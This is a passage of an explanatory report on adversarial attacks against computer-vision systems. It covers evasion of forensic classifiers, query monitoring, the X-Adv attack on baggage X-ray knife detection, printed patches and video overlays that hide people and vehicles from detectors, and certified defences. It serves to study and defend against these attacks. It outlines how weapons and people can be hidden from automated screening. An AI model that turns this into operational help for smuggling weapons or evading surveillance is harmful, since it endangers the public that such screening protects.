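| Average of all three | 95.2% | 85.5% |

Averaging the models' outputs gave the best result in both columns, but its error rate still rose from about one in 21 answers to one in 7. An investigator sorting 100,000 pictures would face roughly 14,500 errors instead of 4,800 if the suspect had altered every file.

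These scores are averaged over all the categories. Someone hiding guns would attack only the "weapons" output, where the result could be much worse than the average. The combined system's advantage may also shrink once an attacker knows about it, since Cai and colleagues' program already fools 20 models as a group.

### Adversarial training and its price

The defence with the best record is adversarial training. It minimises the average error as ordinary training does, but first replaces each image with the worst version of it that an attacker could make:

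minimise, over the weights w, the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of loss(w, x + δ, y) ]

x is a training image, y its correct label, and δ the change, which may not exceed ε at any pixel. The loss measures the error. In practice the program attacks each image with the network's current weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the attacked version, and goes on to the next images. The attacks have to be fresh each time because the network's weak points move as it learns. With a ten-step attack, every image needs about eleven rounds of calculation instead of one.

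Researchers usually test the result with AutoAttack, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, also uses it. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) applied AutoAttack to classifiers from that ranking, using 1,000 photographs and changes of up to 4 of the 255 brightness steps. One 2024 model correctly classified 79.1 per cent of the ordinary photographs and 53.1 per cent of the attacked ones. A model a little over half its size scored 75.0 and 53.6 per cent. These are strong results, though not the highest on record. Both models still mislabelled almost half of the attacked photographs, even though few people would notice the changes.

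*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes lower accuracy in the absence of an attack as a common trade-off of adversarial training. The loss is hard to measure because, as *VanillaBench* points out, comparisons with the general leaderboards also reflect differences in network design. As a rough guide, the 2024 model's 79.1 per cent on ordinary photographs is about what InceptionV3, a 2015 design, achieved without any protection. For a gun detector, lower accuracy means more missed guns or more false alarms every day, in exchange for resistance to an attack that may never come. The trade-off is easier to justify for an upload filter that constantly faces deliberate evasion.

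The forensic model ViT B16 kept 81 per cent accuracy under attack, far more than classifiers trained specifically to resist attacks. The forensic scores probably overstate how well those models would withstand a determined attacker, because five categories are easier to distinguish than a thousand and ten steps of one attack are a milder test than AutoAttack.

Adversarial training slows down an attacker who can only query the model. Within 1,000 queries, Liu and colleagues fooled an ordinary classifier on 97.5 per cent of photographs and an adversarially trained one on 48.5 per cent, although the two had different designs. The protection covers the kind and strength of change used in training. If training was limited to changes of a few brightness steps, a bold printed pattern is well outside what it covers.

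### Limiting and watching the queries

A cap on queries would have stopped most of the 2017 and 2018 attacks. Few customers have an honest reason to submit 11,550 slightly different versions of one picture, and no customer needs to submit 2.7 million. A cap does much less against an attack that needs 20 queries, and nothing against pictures made entirely on other models. Hiding the scores has also become less useful. It is still a real obstacle to forcing a particular label, but Liu and colleagues' untargeted attack never used scores.

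Monitoring relies on the similarity between an attacker's queries. The monitoring system Blacklight stores a compact fingerprint of each submitted picture and raises an alert when too many fingerprints match. Liu and colleagues tested it against six earlier attacks. It caught five every time and the sixth 95 per cent of the time, after an average of 2 to 11 queries, depending on the attack. It also caught the original version of their own attack in more than three-quarters of attempts. A version adapted to Blacklight was never caught, but it fooled the classifier on only about 42 per cent of pictures within 100 queries. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) advises defenders to check also for distortions that follow the edges of objects, because tools that look only for unusual fine-grained noise can overlook them.

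The value of query defences also depends on whether an attacker can query the system. Anyone can open an account with a public image service, and an upload filter reveals its decision each time it accepts or rejects a file. A suspect can't query a forensic tool on a police network, but may be able to test images on a copy if the same product is on sale or its model is public. Otherwise, the suspect has to rely on transfer, using images that fool a different model, which produces no suspicious series of queries. Having people check a random sample of the files that the software marked as benign helps against transfer, because a change too faint to notice leaves the rifles visible to them.

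## Baggage X-ray detectors that miss knives

The researchers who attacked Google's image service edited their image files, but someone packing a suitcase can't edit its X-ray image. Repainting a knife would not help either. These obstacles seemed to protect baggage screening from adversarial examples until 2023, when a team led from Beihang University in Beijing developed an attack that overcame both. It worked well in simulation but less reliably on a real scanner.

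### What an X-ray picture records

A camera records light reflected from surfaces. A baggage scanner sends X-rays through the bag and measures how much of the beam comes out on the other side. For a single object, the result follows a simple law:

I = I₀ × e^(−μx)

I₀ is the strength of the beam going in, I is its strength coming out, x is the thickness of the object, and μ measures how strongly its material absorbs X-rays. If μx is 0.7, about half the beam gets through. A coat of paint is so thin that it barely changes the result, so a printed pattern like the turtle's doesn't show up in the X-ray image.

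When two objects overlap, their values of μx add, so the fractions of X-rays they let through multiply. If one object lets through a half and the other a fifth, a tenth gets through where they overlap. Both objects contribute to the same pixel, whereas in a photograph the nearer one would hide the other, and a single denser object could produce the same pixel value. In *OneFocus*, Wen, Gao and colleagues (2026) used this rule to make realistic artificial scans by adding the absorption of a prohibited item to that of an ordinary bag. Blending the two images as if they were photographs gives the wrong brightness.

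Most scanners use beams of more than one energy because materials absorb them differently, which lets software give each type of material its own colour. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (Cani, Diou and colleagues, 2025) explains that most machines in use take flat pictures from a single direction. Scanners that build a three-dimensional image are slower and much more expensive. A detector therefore has little to use except outlines and these artificial colours, and the belongings in the image often overlap.

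### Why this looked like protection

The attacks described so far all changed pixel values or surface colours. *X-Adv* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) lists further obstacles to attacking a baggage scanner. Other belongings may overlap anything the attacker adds to the bag. Manufacturers keep their image processing secret, and it differs between machines. Staff will not let a passenger send the same bag through repeatedly to see what the software reports, which rules out attacks that need thousands of queries.

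The passenger decides what goes into the bag, and everything in it affects the X-ray image. Scanners are also fairly easy to simulate because paint, gloss and room lighting don't affect the image, and an attacker with a good simulation doesn't need to query the real machine.

Liu and colleagues designed harmless objects that disrupt the detection of a blade in the same bag. As with the turtle, a program adjusted the objects step by step to increase the detector's error, but it used a simulated scanner instead of the graphics software. The team ruled out hiding the blade behind something because they expected staff to notice.

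### Results in simulation

The first test of the method used OPIXray, a public collection of 8,885 artificially composed scans showing five kinds of blade. Results were measured by mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many objects a detector finds with how often its reports are right. A report counted as right only if its label was correct and its box matched the true one closely enough. The attack was white-box, meaning that the attacker had full access to the detector's model.

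| Detector | mAP without attack | mAP with ordinary objects added | mAP with designed objects added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 72.23 | 61.46 | 19.20 |
| Faster R-CNN | 64.92 | 53.05 | 23.33 |
| DOAM | 74.02 | 67.79 | 23.05 |
| LIM | 73.07 | 66.44 | 22.46 |

SSD and Faster R-CNN are general-purpose detectors, while DOAM and LIM are specialised for X-rays. The "ordinary" objects were the starting versions, before the program adjusted them. Extra clutter alone lowered the detectors' scores by between 6 and 12 points. For DOAM, the design of the objects accounted for about 45 of the 51 points lost.

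Objects designed against one detector also worked on the others, which scored between 27 and 55. This was an easy test of transfer because all four detectors used the same underlying network and had learned from the same scans. An attacker at an airport would know neither the network nor the training images.

The effect was smaller on HiXray, a collection of X-ray images of everyday items such as power banks, bottles and laptops, where DOAM's score fell from 63.43 to 38.96. Its score for laptops fell only from 97.14 to 95.49. The team suggest that a laptop fills so much of the picture that the detector still has plenty of evidence for it.

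### Eighty scans on a real machine

For the physical test, the team packed the finished objects alongside blades and borrowed belongings. Workers put them through a commercial scanner of a type common at stations and airports, producing 80 images. The team then ran three detectors on these images. All three had been trained on other scans the team had collected.

| Condition | DOAM | Faster R-CNN | LIM |
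|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.35 | 95.35 | 96.20 |
| Best case for the attacker | 33.16 | 24.67 | 29.46 |
| After small shifts | 50.97 | 57.38 | 51.38 |
| Random placement | 76.17 | 75.57 | 77.26 |

The attack works best when everything in the bag stays exactly where the program specified, but real luggage gets carried, tipped and dropped on a belt. Small shifts restored about 18 of the 58 points that DOAM had lost, and random placement restored 43. Some of the remaining 15 points may be due to ordinary clutter, because the physical test had no counterpart to the unadjusted objects in the simulation. The attack is therefore likely to be much weaker than the headline figure suggests if the attacker can't control how the bag settles.

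The attack's effect didn't depend on knowing the scanner, the exact detector or the item to be hidden, although the team tested only modest changes in each. They fitted their simulation to one model of scanner and made the test scans on another. They designed the objects against a version of DOAM trained on public data, then used other versions to examine the 80 pictures. When they used objects designed around the everyday items in HiXray, which includes no knives, DOAM still scored only 45.52 on scans of blades.

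### A low score and a bag that gets through

A fall in mAP does not measure how many bags would pass inspection. Suppose a detector finds every knife but labels each folding knife "utility knife" and each utility knife "folding knife". Its mAP for those two classes would be zero, yet it would stop every bag containing one of these knives. *STING-BEE* (Velayudhan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about its own detector's confusions between classes, since flagging any threat is enough to have a bag examined.

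This matters for X-Adv because its main attack was untargeted, so such a swap would have counted as a success. The team also tried a targeted version, meant to hide the blades by pushing the detector towards the label "background". In simulation, this attack looked weaker by mAP, with DOAM scoring 38.82 compared with 23.05 under the untargeted attack. But it caused more missed detections, 1,632 compared with 1,274, in a test set of 1,776 images. The untargeted version had lowered the score partly by producing confident false boxes, which would give staff more reasons to open the bag. The team reported only mAP for the 80 real scans, so how many bags would have passed without any alarm is unknown.

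The paper's summary also describes a successful attack on "a commercial X-ray security inspection system". The scanner was commercial, but the researchers used their own detection software because the manufacturer keeps its models secret. A vendor's software, which may have had to meet a European performance standard, could be easier or harder to fool.

The team also did not test guns. The physical scans contained scissors and three kinds of knife, and detectors generally find firearms more reliably than blades. The laptop result suggests that larger items are harder to obscure this way. But objects designed for one group of items kept much of their effect on another, so guns may still be vulnerable.

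Liu and colleagues advised an airport to keep employing human inspectors, writing that their checks would still make it hard to get a prohibited item through. That is a reasonable expectation, but the researchers report no test of whether inspectors would see the blade or find the added objects suspicious. Much depends on whether a person examines every image or only those the software flags. Cani and colleagues note that people still do most of the inspection, and that fatigue and monotony make them miss things too.

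A second picture from another angle should also make the attack harder, since the simulation assumed a single view from above. *Can a Second-View Image Be a Language?* reports that human operators routinely compare top and side views to identify overlapping shapes. This is hard to reconcile with Cani and colleagues' statement that most machines take single-view pictures, though practice probably varies between sites. An attacker could try to design objects that fool the detector in both views, as the turtle's makers did for many views, but X-Adv did not test this.

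### Three countermeasures

Liu and colleagues' simplest defence was to paste random coloured patches into half of the training scans, so that the detector learned to find blades next to unfamiliar shapes. They also tried adversarial training, described in the previous section, using objects from their own attack. The table gives mAP for both defences.

| Training | Simulation, no attack | Simulation, under attack | Real scans, no attack | Real scans, under attack |
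|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.06 | 23.05 | 91.35 | 33.16 |
| With random patches | 73.94 | 46.69 | 90.57 | 51.16 |
| Adversarial | 73.49 | 53.47 | 91.12 | 59.15 |

The first two rows are for DOAM, but in simulation the adversarially trained detector was an SSD, so the rows are not an exact comparison. Before this training, the SSD scored 72.23 without an attack and 19.20 under attack. Both defences recovered a large part of the loss and barely lowered the score on ordinary scans. Adversarial training usually lowers the accuracy of photograph classifiers by more than that. An operator would have little reason not to use such a defence, although on real scans the better of the two still left the score 32 points lower under attack than without an attack.

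The protection was also narrow. Adversarial training on ordinary pixel changes, instead of added objects, did little against X-Adv. The objects in the successful test were new to the detector but were designed with the same method as those in its training, so an attacker using a different method might do better.

The third countermeasure left the detector unchanged and added a separate classifier to recognise scans that contained adversarial objects. The team trained the classifier on examples from an older attack and tested it on their own attack. It was right for 57 to 77 per cent of scans, depending on the collection and on the model used to make the training examples. The team concluded that it had failed to generalise.

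The same classifier did better on their other measure, the area under the curve (AUC), which was between 96.5 and 98.9 per cent. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen attacked scan a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A classifier can have a high AUC and poor accuracy if it ranks the scans almost perfectly but its threshold is in the wrong place. Moving the threshold might have made this defence work, if the operator had some examples of the new attack to set it by. False alarms would still limit its use, because nearly all bags are harmless.

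The team told two suppliers of X-ray inspection equipment and an airport user about the results, and says it helped them start improving their detection software with adversarial training.

### Detectors that fail on another scanner

A detector can also lose accuracy when an airport buys a different scanner. Machines differ in beam energy, viewing angle, resolution and the colours they assign to materials. In *ALDI-ray*, Heidari, Wang and Zuo (2025) trained detectors on one part of a three-scanner collection called EDS and tested them on another. The average mAP was 40.19, and the score for knives was only 16.5. The researchers say that people looking at the scans would not notice the differences responsible for the lost accuracy.

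The researchers then adapted the detector using unlabelled scans from the new machine. The method uses two copies of the detector, a teacher and a student. The teacher processes a lightly altered scan, and the student is trained to produce the same output from a heavily altered version of it. This raised the average to 56.4 and the score for knives to 41.4. Replacing the underlying network with a newer design brought the average to about 72.5. An airport could therefore recover much of the lost accuracy without paying experts to label new scans. This matters because *XSeg* (2026) describes retraining for each type of scanner as costly.

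An earlier study from Durham University had better results. In *Evaluating the Transferability and Adversarial Discrimination of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gaus, Bhowmik and colleagues trained detectors on scans from one manufacturer's machine and tested them on scans from another's, then did the reverse. On a scale from 0 to 100, their best detector scored 89 and 94 for firearms and 80 and 88 for knives, about as well as on scans from the machine it was trained on. The task was easier than the one in *ALDI-ray*, with two kinds of weapon instead of ten varied classes.

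The same study also tested the detectors on a third manufacturer's machine, using 200 bags with real weapons and 200 with harmless objects that resembled a gun on X-ray. The detectors found between 40.5 and 85.5 per cent of the real weapons, compared with at least 82.9 per cent in the tests on their own machines. They also raised false alarms on 5 to 21 per cent of the imitations. The detector with the 5 per cent rate, which the study presents as promising, missed nearly 60 per cent of the weapons. The machine and the contents of the bags both changed, so the test can't separate their effects. The imitations were only loosely adversarial, since nobody had optimised them against a particular model, and they caused false alarms, whereas X-Adv aims to make detectors miss real threats.

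Velayudhan and colleagues found far lower scores when they trained detectors on their own collection and tested them on two others. By the usual standard for a correctly placed box, four conventional detectors located between 1.3 and 4.4 per cent of the threats. In *CRaFT-XDet*, Hossain, Mahin and colleagues (2026) report a much smaller decline, from an mAP of 93.9 on the collection used for training to 88.5 and 81.7 on two others. The 81.7 is hard to interpret because it comes from HiXray, which contains no guns or knives.

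Differences between scanners can also hinder an attacker, because objects designed using one machine's images may work less well on another's. But an operator can't rely on this if the detector has become less accurate on the new machine, because smaller changes can then make it miss a knife.

### Models that describe a scan in words

Some newer systems answer questions about a scan instead of only drawing boxes around objects. General-purpose chatbots did this poorly at first. In two sample scans, Velayudhan and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro overlooked a blade and a 3D-printed gun, while another model mistook the scans for medical X-rays. They trained a specialised model, STING-BEE, on 30,044 of the baggage scans they had made and described. It answered 52.8 per cent of their multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 41.9 per cent for the best of three general models.

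Wen and colleagues later reached 72.8 per cent accuracy on their own set of questions with OneFocus, compared with 47.8 per cent for STING-BEE. Training OneFocus on artificial scans of heavily obscured items had raised its accuracy from 64.7 per cent. It was less good at locating items, with a localisation mAP of 32.2 on the team's own scans and 18.5 on another collection, and it often confused prohibited items that overlapped.

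Both teams tested knives and other items hidden under cables, laptops and general clutter, but neither reports a test with objects or images designed to mislead the model. *ALDI-ray* and *CRaFT-XDet* do not report one either, although Hossain and colleagues cite X-Adv as evidence that detectors need to withstand physical attacks. Cani and colleagues list the X-Adv scans among the public collections but did not include them in the six they used to compare ten detectors. Three years after X-Adv, its results are still the main measurements of a deliberate attack on baggage detection.

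These models may be vulnerable because both use openly available image encoders, and Wen and colleagues left theirs unchanged, training only the language part. The attacks on commercial chatbots in the previous section relied on such encoders, but they changed individual pixels in a file, which a passenger can't do. Testing whether a packed bag could have the same effect would require combining those attacks with a simulated scanner, as X-Adv did for detectors.

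### Changing the picture on the operator's screen

Some baggage X-ray systems let supervisors place a picture of a banned item over the scan of a real bag, to train operators and check that they are paying attention. In 2014 Security Magazine reported that security researchers Billy Rios and Terry McCorkle had found a way for an intruder to misuse this feature and cover a weapon with a picture of something harmless, such as socks. The weakness did not involve neural networks. The intruder would need access to a supervisor's machine, but the researchers said the login screen could be bypassed.

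The US Transportation Security Administration disputed that its equipment was at risk. According to Tom's Guide's *Airport X-Ray Scanners Are Vulnerable to Hackers*, Rios said the agency had replied that its software "cannot be hacked or fooled" and that the agency added its own protections. No one reported the flaw being used at an airport.

A human screener is the main safeguard against an attack like X-Adv, because the X-ray image still shows the blade. Tampering with the display removes that safeguard, and adversarial training would not restore it. Protecting against tampering requires ordinary software security, such as sound login controls, restricted access to supervisors' machines and a record of every image that the training feature inserts.

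## Printed patterns that hide people and equipment from cameras

An ordinary camera, unlike a baggage scanner, records the colours of surfaces, so a printed pattern can change what its software detects. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes a printed card, designed at KU Leuven in Belgium, that made the object detector YOLOv2 fail to detect whoever held it. Earlier attacks on detectors had mostly targeted stop signs, which all look much the same. People differ in clothing, build and pose, so it was not obvious that one card could work for all of them.

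### The score that the card suppresses

YOLOv2 divides the image into a grid and predicts five boxes for each cell, each with an objectness score and class scores. A pattern that hides a person has to lower the objectness score, the "person" score, or both.

The team tried all three. Lowering the "person" score tended to make the detector label the person as something else. One pattern, designed to lower both scores together, ended up resembling a teddy bear, and the detector scored "teddy bear" above "person". Such a pattern depends on the classes one detector has learned, so it is less likely to work on a detector that wasn't trained to recognize teddy bears. Lowering objectness avoids this problem because the detector then treats the box as empty, whatever the class scores.

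One card can hide many people because the program designed it using photographs of many pedestrians. The program ran the detector on the photographs and pasted the current pattern onto each person it found, with random changes like those used in expectation over transformation. It then adjusted the pattern to lower the highest remaining objectness score, without changing the detector's weights. As with the turtle's many viewpoints, this favoured details that worked on almost everyone.

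The team then pasted the finished patterns onto people in a separate set of photographs.

| Card pasted onto each person | People still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Designed to lower the "person" score | 77.58% |
| Designed to lower both scores | 39.31% |
| Designed to lower objectness | 26.46% |

The first figure is 100 per cent because the team counted only people the detector had found in the unaltered photographs. A card of random noise hid 13 per cent of them, and the best design hid 74 per cent. About 61 points of that loss therefore come from the design, and the other 13 from covering part of the body with something unusual.

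These figures are for cards that software added to photographs. The team also printed a card and filmed people holding it. They wrote that it seemed to work "quite well", but gave no success rate and found that how the person held it mattered. A guard watching the video would see someone holding a conspicuous card.

### RAND's test with a Jeep and a drone

In 2022 RAND, a US policy research organisation, published *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues of whether such patterns would matter in a military operation. In its scenario, US forces search for a valuable enemy vehicle with software that analyses camera images, radar images and intercepted signals. People check what the software flags, so the enemy aims to make it flag nothing. The study left out decoys and attacks that break into the computer network.

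The researchers first measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the model. A small classifier labelled 73 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly. An attacker with full knowledge of it reduced that to 8 per cent, and one who had to guess its design and collect separate training images reduced it to 18 per cent. RAND advises the military to keep its models and training data secret, but in this test secrecy preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy. The test altered every pixel of very small pictures, so it is a poor guide to how well printed patterns work.

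For the field test, the team drove a Jeep around a remote property with desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres), with and without printed patterns. The team had designed the patterns with full knowledge of the three detectors they ran on the footage. In simulation, the patterns reduced detection almost to zero. Outdoors, at 100 feet, they made the detectors identify the Jeep as two objects. Above about 100 feet, the patterns stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve them.

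The study describes these results without giving detection rates. The detectors were also poorly suited to the task. None had a "Jeep" class, two were trained on pictures of towns, and one of these two often labelled the Jeep a building. Without the patterns, though, all three put a box around the Jeep in most frames.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that software could track a vehicle in video even if a pattern hid it in 99 per cent of frames. At 30 frames a second, the software would still detect the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, which they consider enough. This figure depends on the assumption, stated in a note to the report, that errors in different frames are unrelated. The assumption favours the defender, because neighbouring frames look much alike. If the successful detections came in runs of ten seconds, the same 1 per cent would mean one sighting about every 17 minutes.

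The study concludes that attacks meant to hide objects "pose less risk" to US defence applications than academic research implies. It estimates that hiding something from a distant aircraft could take a pattern as large as a football field, which would be impractical for anything that moves. Ordinary camouflage is often cheaper and more effective. The study recommends analysing each image at several sizes and comparing the results from different sensors. It warns against using a simple majority vote when sensors disagree, citing the 2018 accident in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian after two of its three types of sensor had failed to detect her correctly.

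Retraining can restore a detector's accuracy. In one radar study, simulated metal reflectors on vehicles lowered a radar-image detector's mAP from 57 to 32, and retraining it on images with reflectors raised the score to 56. But retraining only helps once someone has noticed the attack, and Zhang and colleagues concede that attacks that cause missed detections are hard to notice.

### Cars filmed from higher up

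A more recent experiment suggests that the 100-foot limit was particular to RAND's equipment. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, filmed cars with printed patterns from about 40 metres (130 feet) and 60 metres (200 feet). They too had full knowledge of the detector, a version of YOLOv3 they had trained on overhead pictures of cars.

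In simulation, Woo and Lee's pattern lowered the detector's mAP from 56.22 to 5.98. A random pattern in the same place lowered it to 20.01, so about 36 of the 50 points would have been lost without any special design. Woo and Lee nevertheless attribute the loss mainly to the design. Their other measure supports this better, since the designed pattern reduced the average objectness score by 73 per cent and the random one by 29 per cent.

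Outdoors, the average objectness score fell to between 20 and 75 per cent of its normal value, depending on the light, the car and the arrangement of the patterns. A car that normally scores 0.9 would then score between 0.18 and 0.675, so a system with a reporting threshold of 0.6 would miss it in some conditions and still report it in others. The outdoor tests used an uncovered car for comparison, so some of the drop may again come from covering the car rather than from the pattern itself. The arrangement that reduced objectness most in simulation was one of the weaker ones outdoors.

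These cars were still far closer to the camera than the target RAND imagined, which an aircraft would observe from 25,000 feet. A pattern fails when it fills too few pixels, and the height at which that happens depends on the pattern, the lens and the sensor. RAND's conclusion is therefore sound for high-flying aircraft but doubtful for small drones.

### A faint overlay that an operator might miss

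People can easily see printed patterns. *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024) describes an attack that also has to escape a human operator's notice. The study comes from TNO, a Dutch research organisation that works for the defence ministry among others. The researchers added a faint pattern to every video frame before the detector received it, without printing anything or altering the vehicles. An attacker would need full knowledge of the detector to design the pattern, and access to the camera or its video stream to apply it.

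The team trained a YOLOv3 detector on a public collection of videos of nine vehicles, including a tank, a self-propelled gun and a pickup truck, each driving in circles at distances of 1,000 to 4,500 metres. They designed the overlay against this detector and wanted a single pattern that would also work on vehicles and at distances it was not designed for.

In daytime infrared video, an overlay designed only on vehicles at 1,500 metres lowered the mAP at the other distances from an average of 55 to 7. The paper's summary gives the median reduction as more than 95 per cent, but its figures for the seven distances have a median of 90. An overlay designed on two types of vehicle lowered the mAP for the other seven types from 62 to 2. Random noise of the same strength reduced it by less than 1 per cent, so almost all of the effect came from the design. Distance hardly weakens an overlay because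 it covers the whole frame at the same strength however small the vehicle appears, whereas a printed pattern shrinks with its target.

Changing the type of camera weakened the attack. An overlay designed for daytime infrared reduced the mAP by only 29 per cent on visible-light video, and one designed for visible light reduced it by 7 per cent on daytime infrared. These results support RAND's advice to combine sensors, at least if the attacker has prepared for only one of them.

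Van Lier and colleagues chose the overlay's strength by weighing its effect on detection scores against how visible it was to them. At the chosen strength, the mAP fell from 59 to 3. At half that strength, it was still 39. They report no tests with operators but think trained ones might notice the subtle change. The overlay also makes every object disappear, and an operator may become suspicious when the software stops reporting ordinary people and cars. Software could also look for signs of the overlay, which adds fine detail that camera optics would normally blur and can enlarge the compressed video file. They conclude that such an attack is unlikely because military systems have several layers of protection, but that it could have severe consequences. The main protection is to secure the video feed.

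### Distance, angle and an unfamiliar detector

Most tests of printed patterns on people have been as informal as the filming in Leuven. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) tried to make such tests repeatable. They used life-sized cardboard figures of celebrities instead of live volunteers and showed each pattern on a screen, so they could swap patterns without moving anything else. They filmed the figures from 2 to 9 metres away and from several angles.

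The patterns generally had less effect at greater distances, because a distant camera blends neighbouring colours and loses fine detail. The decline was erratic, with sudden jumps that the team could not fully explain. Some patterns still worked at steep angles. In another test, with real people who moved and turned, the patterns usually failed.

*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports results for angle and distance together, but for objects, not people. Yuan and Zhang attached printed patterns to seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and photographed each from about 300 positions. The table shows how often a classifier they had full access to gave the label they wanted.

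| Distance from camera | Less than 15° off centre | 15° to 45° | More than 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 metre | 62.57% | 30.22% | 0.19% |
| 1 to 3 metres | 60.71% | 48.96% | 66.89% |
| Over 3 metres | 24.70% | 20.24% | no figure |

Distance beyond 3 metres clearly reduced the attack's success rate. The effect of angle is less clear, because the success rate beyond 45 degrees was almost zero at close range but the highest in the table a little further away. The seven objects may not have contributed equally to every cell. Yuan and Zhang also repeated the test in the usual way, using software to paste a flat, reshaped copy of the pattern into a picture. For close views beyond 45 degrees, this method predicted a success rate of 60 per cent, but the true rate was 0.19 per cent. The Leuven figures also come from patterns pasted into photographs, so they are weak evidence of how the patterns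 perform on a person seen from the side.

Researchers have studied print quality less. Designers usually steer the program towards colours that a printer can reproduce. Yuan and Zhang varied how strongly they did so and found little difference, but they tested this in computer-generated views, which involve no printing. Bagley and colleagues used a screen instead of a print, so neither experiment shows how much a poor print weakens a pattern.

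Unfamiliar detectors are harder to fool than RAND's test with small pictures suggested. Bagley and colleagues pasted the 2019 Leuven pattern into photographs and ran several detectors on them. They measured average precision (mAP for a single class) for the class "person".

| Detector | Leuven pattern | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, which the pattern was designed against | 24.97 | 92.23 |
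| YOLOv5s, a small newer model | 33.25 | 93.75 |
| DETR, a different design | 51.22 | 77.68 |
| Faster R-CNN | 72.55 | 94.54 |
| YOLOv5x, a large newer model | 80.65 | 88.40 |

Each detector scored 100 without a pattern. The Leuven pattern lowered the largest model's score by only about 8 points more than random colours did. It worked almost as well on the small model as on its original target, so an operator who runs a small model on cheap hardware can't rely on a different detector for protection. The team also ran physical tests of its own patterns on detectors they weren't designed for, and wrote that the results "were not good enough to be reported".

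Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, are more confident that the threat is practical. They argue that earlier patterns attacked only one part of the detector and that the other parts compensated. Their pattern lowers the detector's confidence score, shifts its bounding boxes and interferes with the step that discards duplicate boxes. They assume an attacker who sees only the detector's output, and report that the pattern succeeds more often than earlier ones against several detectors. Bagley and colleagues designed their patterns against a single old model, so the failure of those patterns does not rule out success by one built to work across models.

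Much of the disagreement about whether the threat is real stems from differences in who controls the camera's view. A drone pilot can change height and angle, and the owner of the vehicle below can't prevent it. RAND's reassurance therefore applies less to buildings, where a camera above a door is fixed and people pass within a few metres of it, the range at which printed patterns have worked best. People still turn and move as they walk through a door, so a printed pattern is an unreliable way past a well-run system. The risk is more serious for a system that runs a public model with nobody watching.

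### What a certified defence guarantees

Many defences against patterns fail once an attacker learns how they work. A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no pattern of a given kind can defeat it on certain images. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) was the first certified defence for object detectors against patterns that hide objects.

DetectorGuard runs two systems on each picture. One is an ordinary detector, which draws boxes. The other estimates, for each part of the picture, whether any object is there. It is less accurate but harder to manipulate, because each of its readings depends on a small square of the picture. A pattern can therefore spoil only the readings whose squares it touches. Along each side, their number is at most

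(p + r − 1) / s, rounded up,

where p is the width of the pattern in pixels, r is the width of the square behind each reading, and s is the distance between neighbouring squares. In the main tests, p was 32, r was 33 and s was about 8, which gives 8. The picture produced 48 by 48 readings, so a pattern could spoil at most 64 of 2,304, or under 3 per cent.

DetectorGuard then compares the two systems' results. If the second system finds an object where the first has drawn no box, it raises an alert. If the first has drawn a box where the second finds nothing, it accepts the box, so that objects the weaker second system misses don't lower accuracy on ordinary images.

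To certify an object, the program tests the worst case by setting every reading that a pattern could spoil to zero and checking whether enough evidence of the object remains. It repeats this for every possible position of the pattern. If the object passes each time, DetectorGuard will either detect at least part of it or raise an alert, whatever the pattern looks like and however much the attacker knows.

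The guarantee covers one square pattern of 32 by 32 pixels, about 0.6 per cent of a 416 by 416 picture. The table gives the share of objects that Xiang and Mittal could certify with the YOLOv4 detector.

| Image collection | Pattern far from the object | Pattern close to it | Pattern on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC (everyday photographs) | 24.6% | 18.6% | 7.5% |
| MS COCO (everyday photographs) | 10.1% | 6.5% | 1.9% |
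| KITTI (street scenes) | 30.6% | 10.9% | 2.1% |

The last column applies to someone holding a card in front of the body, and there the guarantee covers at most one object in 13. It no longer holds once the card fills more than 32 by 32 pixels, which happens as the person approaches the camera. The guarantee covered large objects more often than small ones. In MS COCO, 44 per cent of the objects were smaller than the pattern itself, and no defence could be expected to protect those. An uncertified object may still be safe, because certification fails if even one position of the pattern might work.

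Xiang and Mittal call their system's drawbacks negligible, but its false alerts would be a serious problem for a surveillance camera. Average precision fell by less than one point, and the system took about as long as an ordinary detector when run on two graphics processors, or twice as long on one. It also raised false alerts on 0.9 to 4.0 per cent of ordinary pictures, depending on the detector and the collection of pictures. At one picture a second, even the lowest rate would produce about 780 false alerts a day from a single camera, unless the system combined evidence from successive frames.

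### Newer defences

ObjectSeeker, a later certified defence, makes copies of the picture with different parts covered, so that at least one copy hides the whole pattern. It then runs an ordinary detector on the copies. It needs no information about the pattern's shape, size or position. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), it raised the certified share of objects by 10 to 40 percentage points, or two to six times, over earlier work and lowered ordinary performance by about 1 per cent.

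ObjectSeeker still assumes a single pattern, and its performance fell significantly when *DisPatch* (2025) tested it on pictures that mostly contained several. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) describes certified defences in general as tied to a preset size and number of patterns, so a guarantee against one card would not hold if two people each carried one. *IPG* (2025) adds that certified defences usually need a lot of computation.

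DisPatch uses a diffusion model, a program that generates pictures from noise, to replace suspicious patterns with harmless content before detection. In tests, this let the detector find people who had been hidden by two types of pattern, including one that covers clothing. Other defences try to locate and remove patterns, or rely on knowledge of what such patterns usually look like. An operator who expects several patterns at once may prefer these methods, but tests against known attacks can't show how well they would work against patterns designed to defeat them.

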